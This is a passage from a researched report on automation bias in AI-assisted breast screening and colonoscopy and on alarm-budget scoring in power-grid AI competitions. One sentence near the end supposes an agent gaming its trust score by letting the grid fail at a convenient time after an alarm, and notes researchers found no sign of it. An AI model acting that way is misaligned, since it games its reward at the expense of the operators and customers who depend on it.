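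Software can mark a suspicious spot, label the whole examination as normal, or give no output. Older products could only place marks, so the reader saw the same lack of output for an image that fell just short of the threshold for a mark as for one that was clearly healthy.

### Cancers that the older software left unmarked

The older products are called computer-aided detection, or CAD. One of them, the R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it also placed an average of two marks per case. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without it, and on average it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity.

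The trial included few cancers that CAD had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases that included many more such cancers. Thirty of the women had cancer, and CAD had failed to mark the right place in 20 of them. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with CAD, and 19 other readers later judged them without it.

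| What CAD had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Placed no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Readers without CAD did somewhat better even on cancers that CAD marked correctly, so they may have been more skilled or more willing to recall. But the gap was almost three times as wide for unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

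Readers had some reason to treat an unmarked case as healthy. In each 60-case set of the original trial, only one or two unmarked cases were cancers, while six to eleven were healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that CAD would do so much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

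*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) uses data from the original trial to compare the same readers' judgements with and without CAD. It covers 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, which showed 82 separate signs of disease. CAD had correctly marked 48 of these signs, and readers judged them suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often when they saw the marks. They judged the other 34 signs suspicious 3.7 points less often with CAD. The two effects nearly cancel out, which explains how CAD could influence readers without changing their average performance.

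Readers using CAD were also less likely to record the unmarked signs at all. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers used CAD to judge how dangerous spots were, although its makers intended it only to draw attention to them. They reject the word "complacency" for this. When software marks so many healthy areas, a missing mark is quite informative, and some dependence on it may be unavoidable.

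The average also hid differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, estimated that CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest. The second estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose how to divide the groups after seeing the data. If it is right, a hospital that gives CAD to everyone may reduce its best readers' sensitivity on the difficult cases where it most needs them.

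### Wrong advice from newer AI

Newer systems can also suggest a rating for the whole examination. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when that rating is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

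| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The results show how strongly a suggestion can influence a reader, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the researchers simulated the AI. They also made it wrong in 30% of the later cases.

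In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both omission and commission errors with a commercial AI product. Ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI (0.44 instead of 0.47), so readers may have searched them less thoroughly.

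All ten readers worked without AI first, so part of the drop could be because they recalled fewer women in general in the second round. Specificity on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%, which would fit that explanation. The rise also suggests that readers find it easier to dismiss a wrong mark than to notice a missing one. Making the AI more sensitive would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also produce more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, versus 25 seconds for cases with none.

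Time pressure makes wrong advice more damaging, at least in pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the tumour-cell experiment mentioned earlier. The experts worked alone first and repeated the task with AI two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the tissue images each time. When they gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice, the time limit made the resulting error larger, but it did not make them do so more often.

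The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. More experienced experts relied on it less, while experts who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. An expert's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Warnings can reduce over-reliance if they are strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling participants about CAD's drawbacks before a search task did not reduce over-reliance, but a stronger warning with matching instructions did.

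### Labels only where the AI is confident

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design called decision referral, in which the AI gives an opinion only when it is confident. The AI scores how suspicious each examination looks and compares the score with two thresholds. It labels the examination normal if the score is below the lower threshold, and prepares a warning, known as the safety net, if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls between the two, the AI abstains and the radiologist reads the images without its help.

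They simulated the design on past examinations from two German sites whose images the AI had not trained on. Working alone, the AI was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and left the others to the radiologist, the combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and 1.0 on specificity, because the AI was more accurate than radiologists on the cases it decided.

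The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident judgement, so it could not show how they would react to labels and warnings. It also included only cancers that the original screening had found. The AI's maker, Vara, funded the work.

In clinical use, the radiologist reads the images first, and the safety net's warning appears only if they are about to report a highly suspicious examination as normal. The radiologist can accept or reject the warning, which shows where the suspicious area is. The shares in the table are from the AI group of PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues.

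| The AI's assessment | Share of examinations | What the reader sees at first | What happens if the reader judges it normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | "Normal" label | No warning |
| Uncertain | 39.1% | No label | No warning |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | No label | Warning with the location |

Holding back the warning lets readers form their own view before they see the AI's, and it avoids interrupting them when they have already found the problem.

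### What the German study found

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use either the AI viewer or their usual software for each examination. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI, which put 260,739 women in that group and 201,079 in the control group.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the control group's 5.7 (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so the benefit is smaller than it would appear from the detection rate alone.

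The safety net triggered in 3,959 examinations, but in 1,726 of them the reader had already found the case suspicious and saw no warning. Readers saw the warning in the other 2,233, fewer than 1 in 100 of all examinations. They accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 1 in 11 of the warnings shown led to a cancer diagnosis, much better than the 1 true alarm in 54 in the earlier example.

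Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably too strong, because each examination also had a second reader who might have found some of them. But readers also rejected 1,156 warnings, and some of those women may turn out to have had cancer. The researchers plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up.

The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could already see the "normal" labels in the list of waiting examinations. Some read the labelled examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. These radiologists therefore did not use the AI for the examinations where its safety net could have helped.

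This put more of the suspicious cases in the control group, so the researchers adjusted for the AI's label and for which pair of radiologists read each case. The adjustment matters a great deal. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. A check with a made-up intervention found almost no effect, as expected, which makes the adjusted result more credible. The evidence is still weaker than random assignment would give, and Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

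### What "normal" and no label tell the reader

Decision referral removes one ambiguity of the older software by labelling clearly healthy examinations, so the reader need not take an unmarked one as reassurance. But an unmarked examination may still be either one for which the AI has no recommendation or a highly suspicious one whose warning has not yet appeared. An examination that the software failed to process would look the same, unless the viewer indicated the failure separately.

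Readers in PRAIM's AI group found 1,659 cancers among the 105,848 examinations without a "normal" label, or 1 in 64. Among the 154,891 with the label, they found 20, or about 1 in 7,700. "No opinion" describes the AI's confidence in the individual case, but the missing label is a reason to look harder. If a reader judges such a case normal and no warning appears, the AI has only ruled out its highest level of suspicion. A reader who takes the absence of a warning as agreement is making the same mistake as the CAD readers.

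It is unclear whether radiologists understand this. Those in PRAIM received training on the labels and warnings, but Eisemann and colleagues did not report testing what the radiologists thought a blank meant. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, participants misjudged the probability of cancer when they had only statistical information about the software's output. A simple, direct test would be to show radiologists a label, a blank or a warning and ask how likely cancer was in each case.

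It is also hard to tell how much the "normal" label reduces scrutiny. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither the label nor a warning, but clearly healthy images are quicker to read anyway, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group. The AI also assessed the control group's images, which allows a rough comparison. In both groups, readers sent about 5% of the cases the AI classed as normal to a consensus conference, so those using the AI were still willing to overrule it.

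However, they found cancer in only 1.3 of every 10,000 such cases, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The difference is based on 45 cancers in total, and the groups were not comparable, so it is only a reason for concern. If readers look less carefully at images labelled "normal", they find fewer cancers there and the label seems more accurate than it is, which is the loop described at the start. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the error, but only after months or years.

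The AI viewer lets radiologists read "normal" cases in one batch, which could make this worse. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. In such a batch, a radiologist might read thousands of examinations between cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cases the AI labelled "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer examinations to read. If the label is that reliable, a hurried glance may add little, and a programme might do better to skip most of these cases and have radiologists read a random sample without seeing the label. Those readings would measure the label's errors without being influenced by it.

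Another option is to hide the AI's output from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which the AI sent high-scoring cases to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. A mark or its absence could not influence the radiologists, but they also had to read every image.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence on the overall effect, because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. Unlike the AI in decision referral, its AI never abstained and gave every examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring examinations.

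Earlier results showed 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) presents the final results, which add two years of follow-up on almost 106,000 women. These are especially useful here because an interval cancer can be one that both the AI and the reader missed.

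There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim, but the difference is too small to show that AI was better. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is compatible with the large drops in sensitivity seen in the laboratory, because experimenters choose to include many cancers that the AI has missed. Suppose that the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Readers would then miss about three more cancers. If the AI also raises their sensitivity on the other 90 by more than 3.6 points, the programme finds more cancers overall. MASAI's results suggest that the gains outweigh the losses, although a woman whose cancer the AI misses may still be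 worse off than under standard screening.

The balance could change if the AI got worse, for example after a clinic bought a new X-ray machine. Readers who depended on its marks would miss more of the cancers it no longer marked, and the CAD experiment suggests that many would not notice the change.

### Skill after months with AI

If the AI abstains or fails, the result depends on how well the reader can work alone. The best-known evidence that this ability can decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth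 that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 6% drop mentioned earlier is this fall of 6 percentage points, which is about a fifth of the original rate.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two groups, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The centres also became much busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. A detection rate also cannot distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for the AI's highlights, which might fade after a few weeks without them. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the results provide little evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

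A better test would have the same readers judge a fixed set of images without AI every few months, alongside colleagues who never use it. Breast screening programmes could do this fairly easily, since they already keep images with known outcomes. Decision referral might protect skill better than an AI that advises on everything, because readers keep practising on the uncertain cases. The PRAIM data cannot settle this because they come from the radiologists' first months with the system, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that the radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to it.

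## The 2021 power-grid competition and its limited supply of alarms

The warning system in German breast screening could show as many warnings as its threshold produced, but the AI programs in a 2021 competition had only a small allowance of alarms. They ran a simulated power grid and had to warn an imaginary operator when they expected to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules and analyses the results. The programs are long out of date, and the organisers used different alert rules in 2023. But the 2021 rules treated the operator's attention as a limited supply that the assistant had to budget, and the results show some of the problems with doing so.

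RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched the competition series in 2019 to explore whether AI could help its operators, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Rounds before 2021 scored only how well a program ran the grid. For the 2021 round, the host conference, ICAPS, announced in *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* that programs should also be able to "communicate when they are in trouble". Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, attributes the change to the fact that the best programs were still far from perfect, so operators would not trust them to work alone.

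### RTE's plan for a control-room assistant

RTE's researchers had already argued that operators were running out of attention. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI assistant for human grid operators*, describe control rooms where each new application adds screens and alarms. Operators have to rank the alarms and work out how they are connected. The researchers think this was manageable with up to ten applications, but not with many more.

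"Hypervision" is a proposed single interface that presents tasks instead of alarms. Each task describes a problem, such as an overloaded line, and shows its priority, the time left to solve it, recent related events and possible actions. Grouping alarms by cause would not, by itself, show the operator what to do or by when.

In their example, an operator starts work at 7:00. Forecasts show a problem in one area at about 9:00, with three remedies that can all wait until just before then. They also show a problem in a second area at about 8:30, where the operator has only a couple of minutes to carry out the one preventive action. The second problem seems more urgent, but its forecast may be unreliable, so the researchers recommend that the assistant report how uncertain each forecast is, along with any missing or poor data.

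They also want the assistant to consider what the operator is doing, and to interrupt a critical task only for a more critical one. The competition's alarm budget is a much simpler version of this idea, since it doesn't account for the operator's current work.

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a revised version for a 2022 conference, the same researchers warn that persuasive recommendations could lead to over-reliance and loss of skill. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

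### A week on the simulated grid

The competition used a grid with 36 substations and tested each program, or agent, on 24 simulated weeks. Every five minutes the agent could disconnect or reconnect a line, change the connections inside a substation, or adjust the output of power plants. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. It could simulate the immediate effect of an action but could not see future demand or generation.

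If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically. Its power then flowed through other lines and could overload them too, which is how a cascade like the 2003 blackout spreads. To make the task harder, an "opponent" program disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. The week ended in failure as soon as any substation could no longer supply its customers.

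When the agent raised an alarm, it had to specify which of three areas of the grid was in danger. The alarm did not change anything on the grid, and nobody took over. The agent carried on until it failed or reached the end of the week.

### An allowance of three alarms

Each alarm costs 1 unit of the attention budget. The budget regains 1.5 units a day and cannot exceed 3:

- after a five-minute step with an alarm, the budget falls by 1
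- after a step without one, it rises by 1.5/288, up to the limit of 3

An agent therefore needs 16 hours to recover the budget for one alarm, and two days if it has used all 3 units. Over a long period it can average at most 1.5 alarms a day, about 1% of the rate that EEMUA considers very likely acceptable in a process plant, although a grid operator would also get alarms from other systems. The grid program imagined at the start, which found no solution about 6 times a day, could have raised an alarm in only a quarter of those cases.

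An agent with less than 1 unit cannot send an alarm. Suppose it has 1.2 units and detects an overload that it can probably fix. If it sends an alarm, it has 0.2 units left and cannot send another for almost 13 hours. If it stays silent and the fix fails, a blackout happens without warning.

Because the alarm budget is limited, a blank panel could mean that the agent predicts no trouble, or that it predicts trouble but has no budget left. The competition had no human operators to mislead. In a control room, operators would need to see when the assistant could no longer send alarms, or be able to let it exceed its budget in an emergency.

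### What a warning is worth

An alarm counts if the agent sends it between 60 and 10 minutes before a failure. Marot and colleagues reason that an operator with less than 10 minutes has no time to study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. They set the ideal time at 35 minutes before the failure but say that future competitions might adjust it.

A week without a failure earns an alarm score of 100, and a failure without a valid alarm earns −200. If there was a valid alarm, the score depends on its timing and on the area. The printed formula is:

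score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If the agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counts.

This formula does not match the paper's own results. In one December week, the runner-up's best alarm came 40 minutes before the failure and scored 64. The printed formula would give 80 for the right area and about 53 for the wrong one. The published score fits if the timing error is squared and the area was wrong:

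100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 2/3 = 64

All nine alarm scores the paper reports for the two best agents fit the squared version. One of the nine was a perfect 100, and the table compares the two formulas for the other eight.

| Minutes before failure | Printed formula, wrong area | Squared version, wrong area | Score in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 (twice) |
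| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 (twice) |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 (twice) |

The organisers' simulation software, Grid2Op, also squares the timing error in its reward for training agents, so the competition almost certainly did the same. Squaring reduces the penalty for small errors.

Scoring is much harsher at the edge of the window. By either formula, an alarm sent exactly 10 minutes before the grid fails should score 0, but in the results it scores −200. Grid2Op's training reward also treats an alarm at the edge as if the agent had sent none. In one February week, the two best agents sent their alarms at the same moment. The winner's grid failed 10 minutes later, and the winner scored −200. The runner-up's grid lasted five minutes longer, and the runner-up scored 24.

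The total score is 0.7 times the operating score, which measures the cost of running the grid and avoiding blackouts, plus 0.3 times the alarm score. A week without failure also earns the maximum alarm score, so an agent has no reason to prefer a blackout with good warning to a safe week.

### How the best agents used their alarms

About 100 participants entered. The two best agents, from the teams xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks.

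| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

Marot and colleagues conclude that the rules gave teams enough reason to work on their alarms. Alarms accounted for almost two-thirds of the winner's lead over the runner-up, but the top five teams would have finished in the same order on the operating score alone.

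The winner's agent used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the lines, and searched for sequences of up to four actions. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload, so its alarm was close to a signal that it had no recommendation. The runner-up's agent reacted more readily to overloads and lines that were out of service. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and could send one when the estimate exceeded 70%. It used up its alarm budget more often than the winner's agent did.

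The third-placed agent used a tree search to explore possible futures, according to van der Sar and colleagues. The agent also used the search to detect critical situations early and decide when to send alarms.

Even for the winner, most alarms were not followed by a failure. It ran the grid for about 132 days across 24 test weeks, so at 0.63 alarms a day it sent about 83. Only five failures had a valid warning, about one for every 17 alarms. The runner-up had about one for every 26. Some of the other alarms probably concerned real dangers that the agent then dealt with, and an operator might still have wanted to know about those. But an operator who judged the alarms by whether a blackout followed would soon expect nothing to happen.

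The alarms were also poor at locating the problem. Only one of the nine that scored earned full marks for the area, while guessing at random among three areas would have got about three right. Some of the other eight may have flagged several areas, which earns no bonus in Grid2Op's training reward.

In six of the seven failures that scored −200, the agent sent an alarm exactly 10 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues explain that these late alarms often followed an attack on an important high-voltage line. The agent probably sent the alarm when the overload appeared, but the grid then collapsed within two steps. To earn any points, the agent would have had to warn before the attack that the grid could not withstand the loss of another line. FirstEnergy's operators needed the same kind of warning in 2003, after their first line had tripped.

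The competition scored a warning 10 minutes ahead the same as no warning, though it might still be useful in a real control room. Operators would have little time for analysis, but they might be able to disconnect some customers to prevent a larger blackout.

### Good timing by running out of budget

In two of the failing weeks, both agents sent their best alarms 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout. This timing is weak evidence of foresight, because both agents had then used up their alarm budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could. Marot and colleagues write that the agents "luckily" ran out at the right time.

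In a January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget for another. The winner got through the same period with four actions in sequence and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It had saved enough budget to send a valid alarm 20 minutes before the grid failed.

A well-timed last alarm is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict failures. A better test would compare the agent's estimated risk at every step with what happened afterwards, including steps when it lacked the budget to send an alarm. Designers could do this by having the agent record the alarms it would have sent with an unlimited budget.

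### Why a simple rule suited an agent that does nothing

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on two example agents. One agent never acted, while the other was more capable and simulated many possible actions before choosing one. Each agent faced 24 month-long scenarios and completed none, so the rules had 24 failures to warn about for each agent.

| Alarm rule | Failures with a valid warning: agent that does nothing | Failures with a valid warning: capable agent |
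|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out of service and there is an overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also alarm if losing one of the attackable lines would cause a large overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If the agent does nothing, an overload on a weakened grid almost always leads to a blackout, so the first rule predicts failure quite well. The capable agent can often fix the same overload, but the rule sends an alarm anyway, which uses up budget the agent may need later.

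The capable agent's failures are also harder to predict. It already handles the simple problems, so the failures that remain tend to have more complex causes. The second rule helps with sudden attacks because it checks in advance what would happen if another line were lost, but it doesn't account for how the agent could respond.

The share of failures that an agent predicts can therefore be misleading on its own. If the do-nothing agent had timed all 21 of its warnings perfectly and named the right area each time, its alarm score would have been 62.5, higher than the winner's 51.94, although the two faced different scenarios. The do-nothing agent's operating score would have kept it from winning, but an assistant that mainly predicts the results of its own inaction would be little help to an operator.

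The same difficulty should affect other assistants as they improve, because their failures become rarer and harder for a simple rule to recognise. Marot and colleagues suggest training a model to decide when to send alarms. Such a model would need to learn from the failures of the particular agent it monitors, and a better agent has fewer failures to learn from.

### Active warnings and confidence scores

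An assistant can also indicate low confidence without an alarm. Marot and colleagues distinguish a passive approach, in which every recommendation comes with a confidence score, from an active one, in which the assistant sends a warning when its confidence is low. Both may give the operator the same information, but the operator has to notice a low score, while a warning is meant to draw their attention to it.

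*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a passive design for grid control. The AI model recommends an action and shows the action's predicted effect and its own confidence. The operator can then accept the action, ask for more information or look for a different action.

A confidence score doesn't interrupt the operator, and it can be useful even when the assistant is only slightly unsure. But it helps only if the operator reads it, and someone who has seen high scores for months may stop checking them. When the assistant has no advice, there may also be nothing for a score to describe, and the operator needs an explicit signal that there is no recommendation.

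Experiments with people give some support to both approaches. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice in flight. Those who saw updated confidence values made more accurate decisions than those who saw only an overall reliability figure. But *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can increase workload, and that researchers have recently turned to showing it selectively.

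Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested selective cues online with 116 participants, who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The reliability of the drone's automatic inspection could change with the weather. The system monitored how participants relied on the drone and showed a cue when their trust seemed wrong for the conditions. The cues improved trust and team performance, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*.

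These cues responded to the person's behaviour, whereas the competition's alarms depended on the agent's chances of success. A grid assistant could combine the two by interrupting mainly when its confidence is low and the operator seems to be following its advice without checking. This would save some alarms, but the assistant would need a reliable way to tell whether the operator is checking, which the click logs in the AutoCAMS experiments did not provide.

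### What the budget leaves out

A false alarm uses some of an agent's budget but does not lower its score. An agent that sends 10 alarms in a safe week gets the same alarm score as one that sends none. Sending an alarm when the budget is full has almost no downside, because the agent cannot save any more units.

Suppose an agent has all 3 units and estimates a 1% chance of a blackout in 35 minutes. If the blackout happened, a warning in the right area would raise the alarm score from −200 to 100, so sending one gains 3 points on average. The agent loses by sending it only if it later needs more alarms than it has left. An agent that followed this reasoning would send many alarms, and 99 in 100 of them would be wrong.

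The budget would still limit it to about 1.5 alarms a day, which would prevent an alarm flood but do little to prevent alarm fatigue. If operators studied each alarm for half an hour, they would spend about 45 minutes a day on them, almost always for nothing. The two best agents raised fewer alarms than the rules allowed, but the scoring doesn't guarantee that other agents would do the same.

One remedy would be to return the unit if an alarm proved relevant and deduct extra if it did not. Marot and colleagues describe something similar in their general model, where relevant warnings improve the relationship with the operator and irrelevant ones harm it. Under the competition's rules, however, every alarm uses up the same amount of the supply.

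Relevance would be hard to judge in a real control room, though. The competition counts an alarm as valid only if a failure follows, but a good alarm should lead the operator to prevent the failure, and it would then look false in the records. Scoring it fairly would require simulating what would have happened if the operator had not acted.

The budget also recovers at the same rate regardless of grid conditions. An operator may have plenty of attention to spare on a quiet night but very little during a storm, when the operator is also most likely to have to step in for the assistant. Standards for process plants, by contrast, set separate limits on alarms for normal operation and for the minutes after an upset.

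### A model of trust without an operator

The competition's idea of trust comes from business consulting. Charles Green's "Trust Equation" first appeared in the book *The Trusted Advisor* in 2000, according to Trusted Advisor Associates' *Understanding the trust equation*. In the equation, trust increases with credibility (whether people can believe what someone says), reliability (whether that person does what they promised) and intimacy (whether others feel safe confiding in them), and decreases with self-orientation.

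Marot and colleagues use the first three. In his 2022 slides, Marot matches each one to parts of the competition: credibility to giving the time and place of the danger, reliability to running the grid well and warning of failures, and intimacy to respecting the attention budget. Marot and colleagues judge the two best agents reliable but weak on credibility and intimacy, and conclude that operators could not yet trust them enough.

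The match is loose, especially for intimacy. Trusted Advisor Associates consider intimacy and self-orientation "exclusively human", and an agent doesn't gain an operator's confidence just by rarely interrupting. The omitted term might also have been useful, because an agent could in theory raise its own score at the operator's expense, for example by letting the grid fail at a convenient time after an alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the weeks when the grid failed and found no sign of it.

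By Lee and See's standard of calibrated trust, an operator could trust a mediocre agent appropriately or a very good one too much. The competition could not test for either, because a formula stood in for the human operator. It measured whether agents sent alarms within a certain window, not whether a person would notice those alarms, believe them or could save the grid in the time left.

A follow-up experiment could put trained operators in charge of the simulated grid and let them take over from the agent. Some operators would work with an agent that had an alarm budget of 3, and others with an agent that had a larger one or none. The researchers could compare how many blackouts each group prevented, how much time they spent on unnecessary alarms, and what they did during failures without an alarm. The last comparison matters most for over-reliance, since an operator who has learned to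 wait for the alarm may handle those failures worse than one who never had the agent.

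## Grid assistants in and near the control room since 2023

When the power-grid competition returned in 2023, it replaced the alarm budget with a requirement that agents flag, in advance, the line failures they could not handle. Since then, researchers have trained separate models to predict when an agent will fail, and the Dutch grid company TenneT has put an AI-based assistant into its control room.

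### Alerts about particular lines

RTE and the Paris region ran the 2023 round on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, according to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). An opponent program again disconnected lines without warning. At every five-minute step, an agent could send an alert about any line the opponent could attack if it predicted that it could not keep the grid running after losing that line.

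After an attack, the simulation checked whether the agent had sent an alert for that line, and whether the grid was still running an hour later. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* sets these default rewards for training agents:

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Under the 2021 rules, agents often sent their alarms only after a sudden attack, when the grid was about to collapse. In 2023 an agent could send its alert while the grid was still healthy, because the alert described what would happen if a line failed. The code checks only for an alert at the step when the line fails, so an earlier alert counts only if the agent keeps repeating it until then.

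The rewards favor an alert when q, the chance of a blackout if the line fails, is above 1/7, or about 14%. An alert earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, and staying silent earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. In 2021, an agent with a full budget could gain by sending an alarm for a 1% chance of a blackout, so the 2023 rewards discourage false alerts much more.

However, they do so only for lines that the opponent attacks. RTE's reward for the 2021 alarms cannot run without an attention budget, but the 2023 reward has no limit on the number of alerts. An agent that flagged ten lines all day would send 20 alerts every ten minutes, twice the rate at which an alarm flood begins in a process plant, and hardly any of them would affect its score. A control room could avoid the flood by keeping flagged lines in a list on screen and drawing attention only to changes.

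A simple example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each attackable line and sends alerts for the worst cases, unless the remaining lines would stay below 99% of their limits. A more capable agent would also need to consider whether it could fix the resulting overloads.

### How alerts decided the 2023 result

The total score gave a weight of 0.6 to running the grid, 0.25 to alerts and 0.15 to the use of renewable energy, according to the scoring code from RTE (2023). Artelys, a company that develops energy software, published the scores of the top three teams:

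| | Total | Operation | Alerts | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 61.13 | 85.1 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 48.97 | 98.1 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 46.55 | 90.14 |

The runner-up beat Artelys on both operation and renewables, by a total of about 2.2 points after weighting, but Artelys gained 3.0 on alerts and won. Without the alert score, and with the other two weights scaled up to match, the runner-up would have won by 69.2 to 66.2. In 2021, alarms had not changed the order of the top five.

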